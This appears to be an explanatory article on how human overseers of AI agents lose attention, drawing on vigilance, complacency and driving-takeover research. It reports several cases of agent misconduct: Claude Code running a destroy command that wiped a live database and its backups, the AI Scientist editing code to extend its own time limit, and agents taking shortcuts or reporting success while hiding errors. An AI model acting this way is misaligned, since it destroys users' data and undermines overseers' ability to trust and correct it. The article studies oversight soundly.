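# Keeping human overseers engaged when supervising mostly reliable AI agents

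## What supervising a mostly reliable agent involves

A person who oversees automation watches a machine do a job largely by itself and steps in when it goes wrong. Pilots have done this with autopilots for decades, and drivers do it with cars that steer themselves. More recently, programmers and office workers have begun to do it with AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps with little human input. These machines usually work, and people who have watched one succeed hundreds of times tend to stop watching closely, which leaves them poorly placed to act when it fails.

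A coding agent writes and runs software on request. Suppose one shows a programmer each command and waits for a click before running it. Over an afternoon, the programmer approves a hundred harmless commands, such as listing the files in a folder, running the tests or installing a package. The next command would delete the company's live database, but the request appears in the same box with the same button. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, tested a similar situation by replacing one request in a session with a dangerous command that would never run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that testers blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

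*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, which the engineer Alexey Grigorev published under the name alexeyondata, describes a real loss in February 2026. Late one evening, Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud service. The agent was working through Terraform, a tool that builds and deletes cloud infrastructure from a written description and keeps a record of what exists, called the state file. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform started building everything again. He noticed that the list of new resources was far too long, so he stopped the agent and told it to remove the duplicates.

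While the cleanup ran, Grigorev fetched the old state file. He did not notice the agent unpack it. The agent then said it would run "terraform destroy" because this would be cleaner than deleting items another way. That seemed logical to him, and he let it go ahead. But the state file now described his live course platform, and the command deleted two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, along with the automatic backups. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to the setup mistake on the new laptop. Grigorev put more of the blame on himself for delegating commands he should have reviewed, which he said "removed the last safety layer".

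Grigorev was the overseer, the person responsible for noticing and correcting an automated system's failures. Overseeing is a trained job in a cockpit or a control room, but with AI agents it usually falls to whoever is using one. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that this person has to pursue their own goal while also approving the agent's actions, judging whether they are correct and foreseeing what they might lead to.

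A user who delegates work to an agent also delegates the choice of method. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes an agent as a language model that turns a goal into a plan, joined to software that carries the plan out. Because the agent chooses the method, a failure can look like a decision. One of the study's examples is the AI Scientist, a research agent that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When its experiments ran past the time limit its users had set, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

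An agent is mostly reliable if its failures are rare enough that most checks find nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that one action in 500 does serious harm and that failures are independent. An overseer who inspects 100 actions perfectly has about an 82% chance (0.998 to the power of 100) of finding no fault, and may think the effort was wasted. Yet a project of 500 actions has about a 63% chance of containing at least one harmful one. Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can even be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because they make complacency easier. This claim is an argument rather than a measured result. The measurements come mostly from older research on the vigilance decrement (the fall in detection of rare signals as time on watch grows) and automation complacency (too little checking of a system because it usually works).

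### Three ways to involve the overseer

The simplest arrangement is passive monitoring, in which the overseer watches and acts only when something seems wrong. In partial driving automation, for example, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver must keep watching the road. Grigorev was doing roughly the same thing in software, where text scrolls past and the agent carries on unless somebody interrupts it.

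A designer who doubts that people will keep watching can add a periodic required input, an action the overseer must perform for the system to continue. Cars use attention reminders, which tell the driver to touch the wheel or look at the road. Coding agents use permission prompts, each of which requests approval for one action before it runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a default in which Claude Code asks before running commands or modifying files. It says this leads to approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. A hand on the wheel shows that a driver is present, but not whether the driver has seen the truck ahead. A permission prompt at least shows the overseer the action, though a click doesn't prove that anyone read it.

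In shared control, a human and an automated system work on the same task at the same time. The best-studied version in cars is haptic. A motor guides the steering wheel while the driver also turns it, and their combined force steers the car. The driver can feel what the automation is doing through the wheel and push against it. Manufacturers already sell a basic form as hands-on lane-keeping assistance. Software has no exact counterpart, but the nearest is probably a person and an agent editing a document together, each able to change the other's work as it appears.

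*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their manipulators, distinguishes sharing control from trading it. A human and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade it when they work on the same task at different times. In traded control, the human delegates the task, supervises, and sometimes takes it back. Passive monitoring is therefore traded control. So is a system with attention reminders, because the reminders are meant to keep the driver ready to take the wheel and don't change who is steering. Permission prompts fit less neatly because the human approves a step without performing it, but the human and computer still take turns.

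*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) defines shared control as human and automation acting together, in one continuous loop of perceiving and acting, on a task that either could perform alone under the right conditions. This narrow definition is meant to correct the common habit of applying the term to any imperfect automation in which the human matters. It excludes warnings and decision aids, because they only make suggestions, and the human decides whether to accept them and carries out the action. It also excludes the stabilising computers on some military aircraft. Pilot and computer work at the same time, but no pilot could do the computer's part, and the aircraft cannot fly if the computer fails.

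By the same reasoning, a coding tool that proposes the next line for a programmer to accept or reject is not shared control, even if it feels collaborative. A single vehicle can combine shared and traded control. If the car applies a guiding force to the steering wheel and has adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car in front, the driver shares control of the steering with the car and trades control of the speed.

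### Losing track and taking over

Trading control only works if the human can take the task back, which depends on situation awareness. This concept, from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, means knowing what is happening, what it implies and what will probably happen next. De Winter and colleagues give the example of a driver who sees that a sports car's front wheel is turned, realises that the car might pull out, and expects to have to brake. A gap at any stage leads to errors at the later ones. Grigorev read the destroy command and understood what such commands do. But he had missed the earlier unpacking of the archive, so he misjudged which resources the command covered and expected a tidy-up.

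A takeover is the moment when the human resumes control from the automation. A driver takes over by steering or braking, while someone supervising an agent halts it and then does the next part by hand, or at least decides what the next part should be. Stopping an agent can take one keypress, but working out what it has done and what state it has left things in takes longer. An overseer who has been following the work has much less to work out than one who has not.

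A silent failure triggers no alarm or failed check, so the overseer has to find it unaided. Charles Billings wrote in 1991 that automation "should never be permitted to fail silently", but drivers in a 2022 study cited by de Winter and colleagues reported silent failures in systems already on sale. The failure in Grigorev's case was also silent. The destroy command finished normally because Terraform had deleted exactly what the state file listed. He found out when he visited the course platform and it was down.

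### Why the evidence comes from driving, and where software differs

Driving has by far the richest set of experiments on people supervising automation of this kind. De Winter and colleagues cite one review of 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over from a car that drives itself until it hands back control, and another of 189 studies on the design of takeover warnings. Part of the reason is that members of the public can buy these cars, and the failures end up in official figures. Carmakers reported almost 400 crashes involving automated driving technologies on US roads between July 2021 and May 2022, though that number gives no crash rate without the distance driven. Driving also suits experimenters because in a simulator they can make the automation fail at the same bend for every participant and time the response. However, De Winter and colleagues found only a few studies that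 directly compared shared and traded control, so most conclusions about which is better have to be drawn from separate experiments.

Users of AI agents are more like drivers than pilots in their background and preparation, although aviation has the longer history. Airlines select pilots, train them extensively and put them in pairs, with checklists and air traffic control to help. Pilots also generally have far more time to respond than drivers do. Drivers have almost none of this support, and neither does someone who installed a coding agent last week.

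Drivers and people supervising agents have different amounts of time to respond. Proposals for cars that let the driver do something else typically allow 10 to 30 seconds for a takeover, and automatic emergency braking may cut in with less than a second left before impact. An agent stopped at a permission prompt can wait for hours. Grigorev could have spent an hour checking what the destroy command would delete. But an agent stops only where someone has set it to, and one that runs without prompts can leave a human no useful time to respond. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, published in September 2026, relays a developer's account of Claude Code deleting 48,218 files from a live project, or roughly 470 a second. The account rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Mitchell and colleagues note more generally that agents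 produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them. Findings about how many seconds a driver needs therefore apply poorly to agents, which may give a human much more time than a car does or too little to be useful.

Software also differs from driving in how much can be undone. A programmer can often restore yesterday's version of a file, so an overseer who misses a mistake may still be able to fix it hours later, whereas nobody can reverse a collision. But it is hard to be sure that an action can be undone. Grigorev believed he had backups until he found that they had been deleted along with the database. Amazon's support staff restored his data a day later from a copy that he could not see in his own account. Some actions, such as leaking private data, cannot be undone at all. Several of the safeguards Grigorev later added don't depend on anyone's attention: deletion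 locks, backups stored separately, and a nightly test that a backup can be restored. Such measures reduce the harm a lapse in attention causes, and driving has few equivalents.

The most important difference for attention is probably what the overseer has to judge. A driver mainly has to notice events, such as the car drifting out of its lane or traffic stopping ahead, which anyone who can drive will recognise once they look. An agent's overseer often has to judge content. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as assessing each decision point as a task expert, while keeping track of the agent's plan and everything it has done so far. Grigorev faced both kinds of problem in one evening. The absurdly long list of new resources was close to an event, and he caught it at once. The destroy command looked plausible, and what made it dangerous was in a file he had not inspected. Passi and Singh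 saw the same problem in the laboratory, where agents appeared to complete a scientific task but closer review found a shortcut or misaligned data. Watching the road is most of what a driver needs to do to spot a hazard, but an agent's overseer has to do much more than watch the screen, so evidence from driving about where people look should count for less here than evidence about whether they keep checking.

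The EU AI Act addresses part of the problem. *Article 14* (European Commission, consolidated July 2026) requires providers to build "high-risk" AI systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, monitor them for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to over-rely on a system's output), interpret that output, override it and stop the system safely. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did not change this wording but postponed its application to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), objects that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias without adequately addressing the design and working conditions that cause it.

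## Why attention fades when failures are rare

People miss the failures of a mostly reliable system for at least four reasons. Their attention drops the longer they watch. When failures are rare, they need stronger evidence before they report one. They come to trust a system that keeps working, so they turn to other tasks. And somebody who only watches a job usually understands its current state less well than somebody doing it. The falling catch rate in Anthropic's test of Claude Code could have come from any of these causes. Experimenters have studied them separately, and a remedy for one may do little for another.

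### Time on watch

During the Second World War, radar operators in British aircraft searched the Bay of Biscay for blips that marked German submarines. They were well trained and had strong reasons to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem in the laboratory. He had volunteers watch a clock-like dial for two hours. Its hand moved one step every second, and they had to report when it jumped two steps, which happened about twelve times each half-hour. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in the book *Workload Transition*, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly. Across later experiments, at least half of this decline, called the vigilance decrement, came in the first 15 minutes.

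Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline by interrupting people with a telephone call, giving them a half-hour break or telling them how they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect, according to *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate's (2025) review of 75 years of this research. Telling overseers to review every command carefully may not keep them attentive either. The phone call helped without giving people a rest, which suggests that tiredness isn't the only cause of the decline.

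When people have to inspect events at a faster rate, they detect fewer signals and their detection tends to decline more steeply over time, even if the proportion of real signals stays the same. An agent that issues routine commands rapidly is therefore probably harder to watch than a slower one with the same failure rate.

### Rare targets and the overseer's criterion

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search images somewhat like the X-rays that airport screeners see. Searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* notes that later experiments found the same effect with driving hazards, skin lesions and mammograms. The effect can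 be much larger for extremely rare items. In an airport-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

It is tempting to conclude that people see less well when targets are rare. Signal detection theory offers another explanation. Suppose that every action an agent proposes gives the overseer some degree of suspicion. Harmful actions arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap, because some harmless commands look alarming and some harmful ones look routine. The overseer objects whenever suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how far apart the two groups are. The criterion, c, measures where the threshold lies. Researchers calculate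 both from the hit rate H (the share of harmful actions the overseer stops) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of harmless ones they stop):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. A higher c means the overseer needs more evidence before objecting.

*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reports an experiment whose results can be put into these formulas. Volunteers looked for tools among pictures of toys, clothes, birds and food. When half the displays contained a tool, people missed 10% of the tools and raised false alarms on 0.70% of the other displays. When 2% did, they missed 31%, but false alarms fell to 0.06%. The formulas give a d′ of about 3.7 in both cases, while c rises from 0.59 to 1.37. These figures are rough because they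 come from group averages, but they show how misses can triple without any loss of perception.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, found the same pattern when they pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity moved the criterion by about 1.8 standard deviations, but its effect on sensitivity was 0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so 1.8 may be an overestimate. Some of the extra misses happen because people never look at the target, rather than because their criterion is stricter. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes evidence that people look at fewer objects when targets are rare.

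The shift was about one standard deviation larger in studies that told people after each answer whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people learn how rare targets are from repeatedly hearing "correct, nothing there". A programmer who approves a command and sees it finish normally gets similar feedback, but that feedback is wrong if the command failed silently.

Raising the criterion can be the right response to rarity. For two normal distributions with equal spread, the criterion that minimises expected cost is:

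c* = (1 / d′) × ln[((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)]

The failure rate is p, and ln is the natural logarithm. As p falls, c* rises. Suppose an overseer has a d′ of 2, a false alarm wastes $2 of time, and a miss costs $500.

| Failure rate | Best criterion | Share of failures missed | False alarms on harmless actions | Missed failures per 100,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
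| 1 in 100 | −0.46 | 7% | 30% | 72 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.69 | 38% | 4.5% | 38 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.84 | 80% | 0.2% | 8 |

This overseer perceives equally well and acts optimally at all three failure rates, yet goes from catching nearly every failure to missing most of them as failures become rarer. The total number of missed failures still falls, because far fewer failures occur. A low catch rate alone is therefore weak evidence that an overseer has become careless.

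Real searchers don't always weigh the trade-off so carefully. Fleck and Mitroff let half of their 20 volunteers press a key to reverse their previous answer. When 2% of displays contained a tool, this group missed 10% of the tools, compared with 31% for the others. Many people had evidently got into the rhythm of answering quickly and noticed the tool just after pressing "no". The groups were small, and Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 with *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*. Still, a short delay between an approval and its execution could let overseers reverse some mistaken approvals, provided they notice the problem.

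### What declines during a long watch

Researchers have argued since 1963 about whether people on a long watch become worse at telling signals from other events (a loss of sensitivity) or need more evidence before they report a signal (a stricter criterion). That year, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory reported a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Martin Taylor reported a loss of sensitivity. In 1995, Judi See and colleagues examined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found an average fall in sensitivity with an effect size of 0.73. They concluded that sensitivity does fall in many kinds of task.

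More recently, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) cast doubt on that conclusion in *Beyond detection rate*. They point out that common vigilance tasks produce very few false alarms, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. If false alarms are already close to zero, a stricter criterion can reduce only the hits, and the standard calculation then shows a loss of sensitivity that may not exist. Lapses cause a similar problem, because someone who daydreams for part of the session responds to nothing during that time, whatever is on the screen.

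One way around this is to vary how obvious the signals are. An observer who has become stricter about what counts as a signal misses borderline ones but still reports blatant ones, whereas an observer whose mind has wandered misses both. McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, used this method with 356 people, who had to report when two small marks were unusually far apart. To encourage a loss of sensitivity, the researchers showed the marks 40 times a minute in shifting visual noise. Over time, people became stricter, lapsed more often and became less likely to guess "yes" when they lapsed. The evidence against a loss of sensitivity was decisive. *Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task* attributes the decline in a different task to the same three changes.

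These results challenge resource depletion theory, the idea that sustained attention uses up a limited mental supply, but the dispute isn't settled. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) calls the theory the most popular account of the decrement, but "qualitative and vague". *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports a large fall in measured sensitivity during an 18-minute task. The effect size was 1.09, but only 0.40 for people who received periodic feedback. Because lapses can also lower measured sensitivity, this result doesn't rule out the newer explanation. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, think several causes interact, and they cite experiments in which greater interest and motivation reduced the decline.

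An overseer who has only become strict should still stop an agent's plainly destructive command, but one whose attention has lapsed will approve it along with everything else. Clearer wording in the approval prompt won't help much if the overseer isn't reading it.

Most of this evidence comes from judging simple sights and sounds, whereas overseeing an agent involves judging meaning. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, used a task slightly closer to oversight. On each trial, people saw four three-digit readings for a second and a half and judged whether they came from a distribution with a different average. Lapses again became more common, but people also estimated the average more precisely, and their overall responses changed little. Performance may therefore decline less over time when people review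 content than when they watch a dial. However, averaging four numbers is very different from working out what a command will do to a live database.

### Trust in automation that keeps working

The Mackworth experiments involved no automation. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied what they called automation-induced "complacency". Forty people steered and managed fuel by hand in a simple flight simulation over four 30-minute sessions. An automated system monitored the engines for malfunctions, and participants were supposed to catch any it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people using the constant-reliability system were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose system varied.

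The average number of failures can't easily explain this, because some of the people with steady automation had the low-reliability version. Consistent behaviour, even when it was mediocre, seems to have let people settle on how much to check and stop revising it. When watching for malfunctions was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. So the problem was how people divided their attention between tasks.

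People delegate work to AI agents largely so that they can do something else, and complacency appeared when people did other tasks while supervising automation. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that complacency affects both novices and experts and that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

### Losing the active role

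Overseers who keep watching a task can still lose track of it because they no longer do it themselves. Human-factors researchers call the resulting difficulty the out-of-the-loop problem. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Their participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with one of five levels of assistance from an expert system, an early kind of AI program that reasons from rules. At the first level, people decided unaided; at the second, the system recommended an option; at the third, it acted if the person agreed; at the fourth, it acted unless the person objected; and at the fifth, it acted alone.

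When the expert system failed and participants had to decide for themselves, those who had worked with full automation took longer than those who had worked manually. They could report the facts of the situation about as well as the others, but they understood less of what those facts meant. Intermediate levels of control reduced this loss of understanding. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it, since participants had the same facts available at every level.

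Endsley and Kiris's result fits Grigorev's misjudgement of the destroy command, but the parallel is only suggestive because they measured decisions about routes rather than software. However, De Winter and colleagues cite experiments in which automation improved drivers' situation awareness. This can happen when drivers have a reason to stay attentive, because the automation takes over the manual work and frees them to watch the road. People who give up the active role can therefore lose track more easily, but they don't always.

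### When a check is worth its cost

An overseer also has to decide whether to look in the first place. A check pays when:

p × q × L > C

Here p is the probability that the action fails, q is the probability that the check catches the failure in time, L is the loss that catching it would prevent, and C is the cost of the check. Suppose q is 0.8, L is $500 and C is $2, perhaps a couple of minutes of a programmer's time. If one action in 100 fails, checking saves an average of $4 per action, twice what it costs. If one in 1,000 fails, it saves an average of only $0.40, which is $1.60 less than it costs. Checking breaks even at one failure in 200 actions.

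By this calculation, somebody who checks less as an agent improves may be making a sensible decision. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki likewise argued in *Attention and complacency* (2000) that missing a failure doesn't prove complacency. In their view, researchers have to show that the person checked less often than an ideal observer would have, and few experiments had established how often that was.

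Overseers rarely know the quantities in the formula, and a run of successes is weaker evidence about p than it seems. After 100 actions without a failure, an overseer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3%, or one in 33. Lowering that bound to the break-even rate of one in 200 takes about 600 actions without a failure. These figures assume that the overseer would have noticed a failure and that the actions are similar, so a perfect record in a test folder is very little evidence of how an agent will handle a production server.

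The loss from a mistake also varies widely between actions. If a mistake would cost $50,000 instead of $500, the same $2 check is worthwhile down to one failure in 20,000. It can therefore make sense to stop checking file listings while still reading every deletion command. A hundred file listings are no reason to read a deletion less carefully, but permission prompts encourage this when they present both kinds of action in the same way.

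A poor check is also less useful than it appears. If fatigue or haste reduces q from 0.8 to 0.1 and the check still takes as long, the overseer gets little protection for the same time, and the break-even failure rate rises from one in 200 to one in 25. Deliberately skipping low-risk actions would be better, because it would at least leave time to check the dangerous ones.

Sometimes an employee spends two minutes of their own time on a check, but the employer or its customers bear the loss from a missed failure. Rewarding each catch becomes expensive as failures become rare. To cover a $2 check with a q of 0.8, the reward per caught failure would have to be $250 at a failure rate of one in 100 and $2,500 at one in 1,000. The second figure is five times the loss in the example. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth mentions a paper that calls a similar problem the "Human-AI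 contracting paradox", in which supervising AI costs more as it becomes more accurate.

A reasonable reduction in checking differs from a lapse mainly in that it responds to risk. An overseer who has reasonably cut back will start looking again when the agent gets access to a new system, behaves strangely or proposes something irreversible, while one who has drifted into approving everything won't notice that any of this has happened.

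### Bainbridge's ironies and the lumberjack hypothesis

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described many of these problems in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers often automate because they consider people unreliable, but still leave people to do whatever the designers couldn't automate. One of those remaining jobs is monitoring, which Mackworth had shown people do badly when little happens. And if a computer has a job because it decides better or faster than a person, the person has no good way to check its decisions as they happen.

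The operator's other remaining job is to take over from the automation, which tends to be necessary in unusual conditions. Operators therefore need more skill than before, even though they get less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the greatest investment in training. She also warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the system no longer can. A coding agent may similarly hide a problem from its overseer by working around a series of errors and then reporting only that it succeeded.

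Her point about monitoring has much stronger experimental support than her point about skill. De Winter and colleagues found little direct evidence that operators lose manual skill through automation, partly because a proper test would need one group to use automation and another to avoid it for a long time. In a related 1958 experiment, people practised keeping a model plane level and pointing straight ahead, then stopped for one or two years. They were worse during the first 15 minutes back than at the end of practice. Other research suggests that people retain continuous skills like this one fairly well but forget the steps of procedures sooner. That is worrying for software, where taking over mostly means following procedures.

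The lumberjack hypothesis later turned Bainbridge's argument into a prediction about the amount of automation. It is named after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. As automation does more of a task, routine performance should improve and workload should drop, but the human should do worse when the automation fails. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Manzey tested this in 2014 by combining the results of 18 experiments, and found the predicted pattern. The harm was greatest when automation went beyond gathering and analysing information to choosing or carrying out actions, and AI agents do both.

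Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning challenged the hypothesis in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). They studied licensed nuclear operators in a realistic control-room simulator and found neither the expected benefits nor the drawbacks of more automation. They doubted that results from simple laboratory tasks apply to trained professionals doing complex work. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study wasn't a proper test. Their objections included the choice of automation, the lack of a measure of routine performance and the possibly low statistical power. They also said the operators' own ratings partly supported the hypothesis.

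The objection about professionals is weaker for AI agents, whose overseers are often untrained and working alone. However, none of the 18 experiments involved a modern agent, which can explain its plan or stop to ask a question. The hypothesis is also only about how badly things go once a failure occurs, while total risk depends on how often failures occur too. If more automation makes failures ten times rarer but doubles the damage from each, the expected loss still falls by 80%. That trade is attractive when an organisation can absorb the mistakes, but much less so when a single mistake could destroy its only copy of the data.

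## Passive monitoring and readiness to take over

How much damage a failure does depends partly on how well the overseer takes over. For example, a driver might be reading on a tablet while the car steers itself along a motorway when a warning sounds about a crashed vehicle blocking the lane ahead. The driver has to notice the warning, look up, understand what is happening, decide whether to brake or change lanes, act, and then stabilise the car at a safe speed in a safe lane. These steps can overlap. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites evidence that the time people need to get their hands and feet into position hardly varies with the situation, perhaps because the movement is close to a reflex. A driver can therefore have their hands on the wheel before they have worked out how to respond.

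Researchers usually measure takeover time from the warning to the driver's first deliberate input, commonly defined as turning the wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way down. The measurement ends before the driver has stabilised the car, so it can't show whether the manoeuvre went well. Researchers assess that through takeover quality, which includes how hard the driver brakes or swerves, whether they check the mirrors and how close they come to a collision.

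The time budget is the time between the warning and the harm, if the car carries on as it is. At 120 km/h, a budget of seven seconds means a warning about 230 metres before the obstacle. Liang and colleagues divide it into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + buffer

The buffer is the time left for the manoeuvre after the driver responds to a warning. A driver who takes four seconds to respond to a five-second warning has one second left, which is too little to stop at high speed.

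### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with a total of 4,556 participants. The average takeover time across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, but condition averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown.

Many of the experiments directly compared two conditions, which shows what makes takeovers slower or faster. The table's figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and type of warning each come from five or fewer studies.

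| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device in the hand | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a film | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Some warning instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
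| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual warning | −1.41 s |

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time. They may check the mirrors or adjust their seat before they take the wheel, so a long takeover time can mean that the driver is being careful. Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers should focus less on making drivers respond quickly and more on giving them enough time, for example by using longer-range sensors.

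The effect of practice matters most for rare failures. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people went through several conditions, so many of the takeovers were not their first. A driver whose car fails once a year gets no such practice, so would probably need longer than 2.72 seconds to take over.

The average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and they are most at risk. For illustration, if takeover times followed a lognormal distribution (a skewed curve with a long tail of slow responses) with a mean of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.3, about 6% of drivers would not have begun to respond within five seconds, and about 1% within seven, unless the urgency sped them up. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* (Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues) cites an earlier review that warned against designing for the average driver for this reason. In that review,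 people took a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer without time pressure than with it.

Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car. Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported. The manufacturers' drivers and the situations they faced may have differed from those in the experiments, so this average doesn't show that ordinary drivers take over faster on the road than in a simulator.

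### Fast takeovers can be bad ones

For *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator that drove itself at up to 120 km/h. The experimenters told them that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it signalled them to take over, and gave them a visual task to do on a screen. After about 14 minutes, the car in front swerved away to reveal an accident in their lane. A tone sounded at the same moment, five or seven seconds before they would hit the accident. Another 17 people drove the route manually, with no tone.

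With a five-second budget, people first braked after 2.06 seconds on average and first steered after 2.27. With seven seconds, they braked after 3.10 and steered after 3.65. They used at least half of the two extra seconds before responding and the rest for the manoeuvre.

The faster responses weren't better. Three people in the five-second group stopped completely when they didn't need to or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Accelerations, which show how violent a manoeuvre is, averaged 6.81 m/s² in this group and 5.67 in the seven-second group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Manual drivers with the same deadlines averaged only 2.89 and 1.78. Few people in either automated group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so a car in the blind spot could have caused a second accident. The extra two seconds did not make up for the drivers having stopped watching, which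 is part of the case for shared steering. However, only 13 manual drivers remained after exclusions, five of them with the shorter deadline, so the size of the gap between automated and manual driving is uncertain.

Liang and colleagues found that researchers recommend time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. Across ten studies, the recommended budget exceeded the typical takeover time by an average of 6 seconds. That margin is probably closer to a minimum than an ideal, because in eight of the ten studies the recommended budget was the longest, or the only one, that the experimenters had tried. They also propose that outcomes improve as the budget grows, reach a peak and then slowly get worse, partly because drivers may take a very early warning for a false alarm, though nobody has yet measured this curve properly.

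Giving people very little time to take over is clearly dangerous. *Supporting the changing driver's task* (Van den Beukel, van der Voort and Eger, 2016) describes an earlier experiment in which disengaged drivers travelled about 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, a gap usually considered safe in manual driving. They failed to avoid an unexpected broken-down vehicle in 47.5% of cases.

### Failures without a warning

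An alarm takes care of the first step in a takeover, which is noticing that something is wrong. Of the 520 averages that Zhang and colleagues collected, 486 came from conditions with a warning. They show how quickly people respond once an alarm has sounded. After a silent failure, the overseer avoids harm only if:

time to notice + takeover time + time for the manoeuvre < time until harm

Most takeover experiments measure only how long a person takes to take over, not how long they take to notice the problem. A driver who looks at the road once every ten seconds may need up to ten seconds to notice a drifting car, and a faster takeover can't make up for that delay. Some drivers look straight at a hazard without acting, so looking may not be enough.

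The other 34 averages, from experiments without warnings, don't fill much of this gap. Warnings made people faster in the experiments that compared the two conditions directly, yet the mean of these averages is 2.40 seconds, against 2.75 with a warning. The mean without warnings is probably lower because those experiments more often involved partial automation, where drivers were already supposed to be watching the road.

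People who never respond have no takeover time, so the average excludes them. If nine drivers brake after two seconds and the tenth hits the obstacle without braking, the average takeover time is still two seconds. For silent failures, the share of people who respond is therefore more informative than the average takeover time.

The takeover experiments apply only partly to the supervision of AI agents. A failed test or a permission prompt resembles a takeover warning because it gives the overseer a reason to look, but a destructive command that finishes normally gives no such reason. A programmer's quick response to every alert is therefore not evidence that they would find the command.

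### A month with partial automation

In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) studied whether drivers keep watching the road in ordinary driving. They lent Volvo S90s with Pilot Assist, a partial automation system, to 29 people in the Boston area for four weeks each. The researchers were from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. Analysts watched video from motorway-type roads and recorded when drivers did something that needed their eyes and hands, such as handling a phone, using the car's screen, eating or grooming.

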